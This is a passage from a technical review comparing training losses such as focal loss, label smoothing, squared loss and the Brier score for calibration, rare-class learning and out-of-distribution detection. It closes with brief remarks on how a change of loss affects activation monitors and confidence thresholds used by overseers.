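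| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.5% (2.1) | 6.5% (1.1) | 7.8% (1.1) | 5.1% (1.1) |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.3% (1.4) | 4.4% (0.9) | 15.2% (0.7) | 1.9% (1.0) |
| Tree-LSTM, film reviews | 7.4% (1.8) | 9.0% (2.5) | 4.8% (1.2) | 16.1% (0.5) |

On Tiny-ImageNet, cross-entropy and label smoothing had nearly the same ECE, but their calibration errors were in opposite directions. On film reviews, focal loss made the model so underconfident that its ECE was more than twice that of cross-entropy. An engineer who switches losses to avoid overconfidence should therefore also check for underconfidence.

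Temperature scaling also removes much of the difference in calibration between the losses. On CIFAR-10, it brought the ResNet-50's ECE to between 1.1% and 1.7% with all four losses. The choice of loss mattered more on Tiny-ImageNet, where focal loss had an ECE of 1.9% and cross-entropy still had 5.5% after scaling.

Calibration on the training set does not help in choosing a loss, since Morosini and colleagues found that training ECE was close to zero for both cross-entropy and another objective, CalMO.

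Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, offer another explanation for focal loss's success. They argue that it lowers the curvature of the training loss and conjecture that lower curvature improves calibration. But low curvature can't be the whole reason, because it also accompanies overconfidence under cross-entropy.

Slowing weight-norm growth may also not be enough to prevent overconfidence when training data are scarce. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained classifiers on small datasets and found that with cross-entropy, focal loss and the Brier score alike, the classifiers were overconfident in their most confident predictions. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, focal loss had the lowest ECE of the losses compared, but it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

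### Squared loss as regression

Squared loss on the scores makes classification a regression problem. If an input's label is +1 with probability q, the best score is 2q - 1, so a user recovers the probability by adding 1 to the score and halving the result. For the input with seven positive labels out of ten, the best score is 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.7.

For more than two classes, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, assign each class a vector of length 1, with all K vectors as far apart as possible. The network outputs a vector f, and the probability of class k is

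((K - 1) f·v_k + 1)/K,

where v_k is that class's vector. These values always add up to 1, but nothing keeps each of them between 0 and 1. With two classes, a score of 1.2 gives a "probability" of 1.1. A system that needs valid probabilities has to clip or recalibrate such outputs.

Hu and colleagues prove that this method recovers the true probabilities from noisy labels in a wide network with one hidden layer, when the hidden weights are trained by gradient descent with an L2 penalty of suitable strength. The largest error in the estimated probability over all inputs shrinks at least as fast as n^(-1/(4d-2)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many examples with two input dimensions and about 275 billion times as many with ten. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual accuracy but gives little information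 about accuracy with a dataset of realistic size.

This result depends on the penalty. A network that fits every noisy label exactly gives each training example a score of +1 or -1, which corresponds to a probability of 1 or 0. Squared loss therefore has a finite optimum at which the network is completely certain. Squared loss stops the scores from growing without bound, but it doesn't prevent the network from memorising noise.

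Hu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy can't match their guarantee, because a network with bounded scores can't express probabilities very close to 0 or 1. This objection is narrow, since a network whose scores can't exceed 5, for example, can still express any probability up to 0.993. Cross-entropy with early stopping also recovers the true probabilities in the linear model with noisy labels.

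Their experiments changed only the loss and averaged results over five runs. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 95.2% accuracy with cross-entropy and 95.0% with squared loss, but squared loss lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.8% to 1.0%. On CIFAR-100, squared loss lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.9 points and its ECE from 9.4% to 6.8%. Squared loss raised the accuracy of Wide ResNets by more than a point on both datasets.

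Squared loss also appeared to make the networks more robust to small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, but most of the apparent advantage came from a weak test. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained with squared loss kept 37% accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack, compared with 1% for cross-entropy. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy was 5.4% with squared loss and 0.3% with cross-entropy. Rounding errors can produce similar false robustness.

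According to Hu and colleagues, Hui and Belkin found in large-scale comparisons in 2020 that squared loss tended to do better on language tasks, while cross-entropy was usually slightly more accurate on images. Plain squared loss, with targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, works poorly when there are many classes, so researchers have had to rescale it.

### Rare classes

The loss also affects how soon a model learns uncommon classes. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model with K classes, each represented by a single input orthogonal to the others. It calculates how long gradient descent starting from zero takes to learn a class that makes up a fraction π of the data.

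| Loss | Time to learn the class, up to a constant | Late training |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (log K)/π | loss falls like K/t |
| Squared loss on scores | 1/π | loss falls exponentially |
| Squared loss on softmax outputs (Brier score) | K/π | cross-entropy on the same data falls like 1/√t if class frequencies drop steeply |

With 1,000 classes, log K is about 7, so the Brier score takes roughly 145 times as long as cross-entropy, leaving constants aside. The delay arises because the softmax gives the Brier score's gradient an extra factor of p(1 - p), which is tiny at the start, when every class has a probability of 1/K. The same factor slows training again as p approaches 1, which is why the logits grow half as fast as under cross-entropy.

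Squared loss on the scores uses no softmax, so a model trained with it learns rare classes sooner than one trained with cross-entropy, and its weights converge to finite values. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that such a model doesn't define a probability distribution over the classes, so they couldn't compare its cross-entropy with that of the other models. Hu and colleagues' formula turns the scores into probabilities, but cross-entropy is undefined whenever the formula gives the correct class a value of zero or less.

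The comparison between losses assumes noiseless inputs. On real image features from ImageNet, Tsiolis and colleagues confirmed that a classifier trained with cross-entropy learned common classes first, in close to the predicted order.

### Accuracy and failed runs

*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) combines focal loss with an extra output class for "unknown". When some wrong class has a higher probability than "unknown", a penalty pushes probability toward "unknown". The target for the correct class is a running average of the label and the model's past predictions, so it is lower for examples where the model has assigned that class a low probability. Without the penalty, the loss resembles focal loss and, like focal loss, approaches its minimum only as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

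They trained networks five times with each loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, with ECE in brackets.

| Network | Socrates loss | Focal loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.3% (3.5%) | 71.9% (7.5%) | 53.9% (6.5%) |
| ResNet-110 | 77.4% (2.9%) | 76.6% (6.5%) | 74.3% (4.3%) |
| Pretrained vision transformer | 91.8% (5.3%) | 69.1% (6.6%) | 58.6% (7.1%) |

The Brier score's low accuracy fits the prediction that models trained with it learn slowly when there are many classes. But on Food-101, which has 101 classes, it gave the highest accuracy of the three, 78.3%, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

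Some focal loss runs failed completely. On photographs of house numbers, focal loss averaged 66% accuracy with a standard deviation of 42 points, which is consistent with three runs at about 97% and two stuck near 20%. Mukhoti and colleagues warned that a high γ can shrink the gradients too early, while the network's predictions are still ambiguous.

Socrates loss didn't always produce better-calibrated models. It left the pretrained transformer underconfident, and on house numbers its ECE was 2.5%, compared with 1.3% for the Brier score. Temperature scaling didn't improve the calibration of models trained with Socrates loss, but scaling each class's logit separately did in most cases. This suggests the models were overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others, which a single temperature can't correct.

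In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) review losses and regularisers designed to reduce overconfidence and conclude that they lack a proven connection to calibration error. They also find that reports conflict on how well these methods work and that the methods often reduce accuracy. Changing the loss requires retraining the model, whereas fitting a temperature requires only a small labelled dataset.

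### Unfamiliar inputs and lost information

A loss can improve calibration on familiar data while making unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise. The table gives the AUC, before temperature scaling, from Mukhoti and colleagues' test of how well entropy separates CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones.

| Network and unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier score | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
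|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, house numbers | 61.7% | 68.7% | 94.8% | 96.7% |
| Wide ResNet, house numbers | 96.8% | 84.6% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-110, noisy CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 72.2% | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| Wide ResNet, noisy CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 71.1% | 85.0% | 82.2% |

Label smoothing did worse than cross-entropy in three of the four tests, possibly because its target is fixed. A network that fully minimizes this loss gives every training image in a class the same logits, so entropy no longer distinguishes typical images from odd ones. Focal loss did better than cross-entropy in all four tests, perhaps because it nearly stops training on an image once the network fits it, before all images reach the same confidence.

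The alternative losses helped less when models were tested on a different dataset from the one used for fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues' Llama3-8B models, fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, had an ECE on CommonsenseQA of 25.4% with cross-entropy, 21.8% with label smoothing and 19.5% with focal loss. All three models answered about 72% to 73% of the questions correctly, so they remained badly overconfident.

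### Effects on monitors

These comparisons measured the models' outputs, and none tested whether a frozen activation monitor keeps working when the model is trained further with a different loss. A bounded loss might not help much, because the failures of frozen monitors mostly involved changes in the direction of the activations, and limiting the output logits doesn't stop the directions inside a network from changing. Squared loss also doesn't prevent neural collapse, according to a 2021 result by Han, Papyan and Donoho that Hu and colleagues cite.

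The loss affects how thresholds on a model's probabilities work. With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class at 0.91, so an alarm set at 0.99 would rarely go off. A rule that sends every case below 0.95 to a reviewer would send nearly all of them. The overseer has to reset both thresholds whenever an engineer changes the loss, even if accuracy stays the same.

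Replacing cross-entropy can also keep a monitor's weights finite, but its training scores may then fail to distinguish doubtful examples from clear ones. If a linear probe has more dimensions than training examples, squared loss without a penalty can give every training example a score of exactly +1 or -1, and label smoothing can give all training examples of a class the same score.
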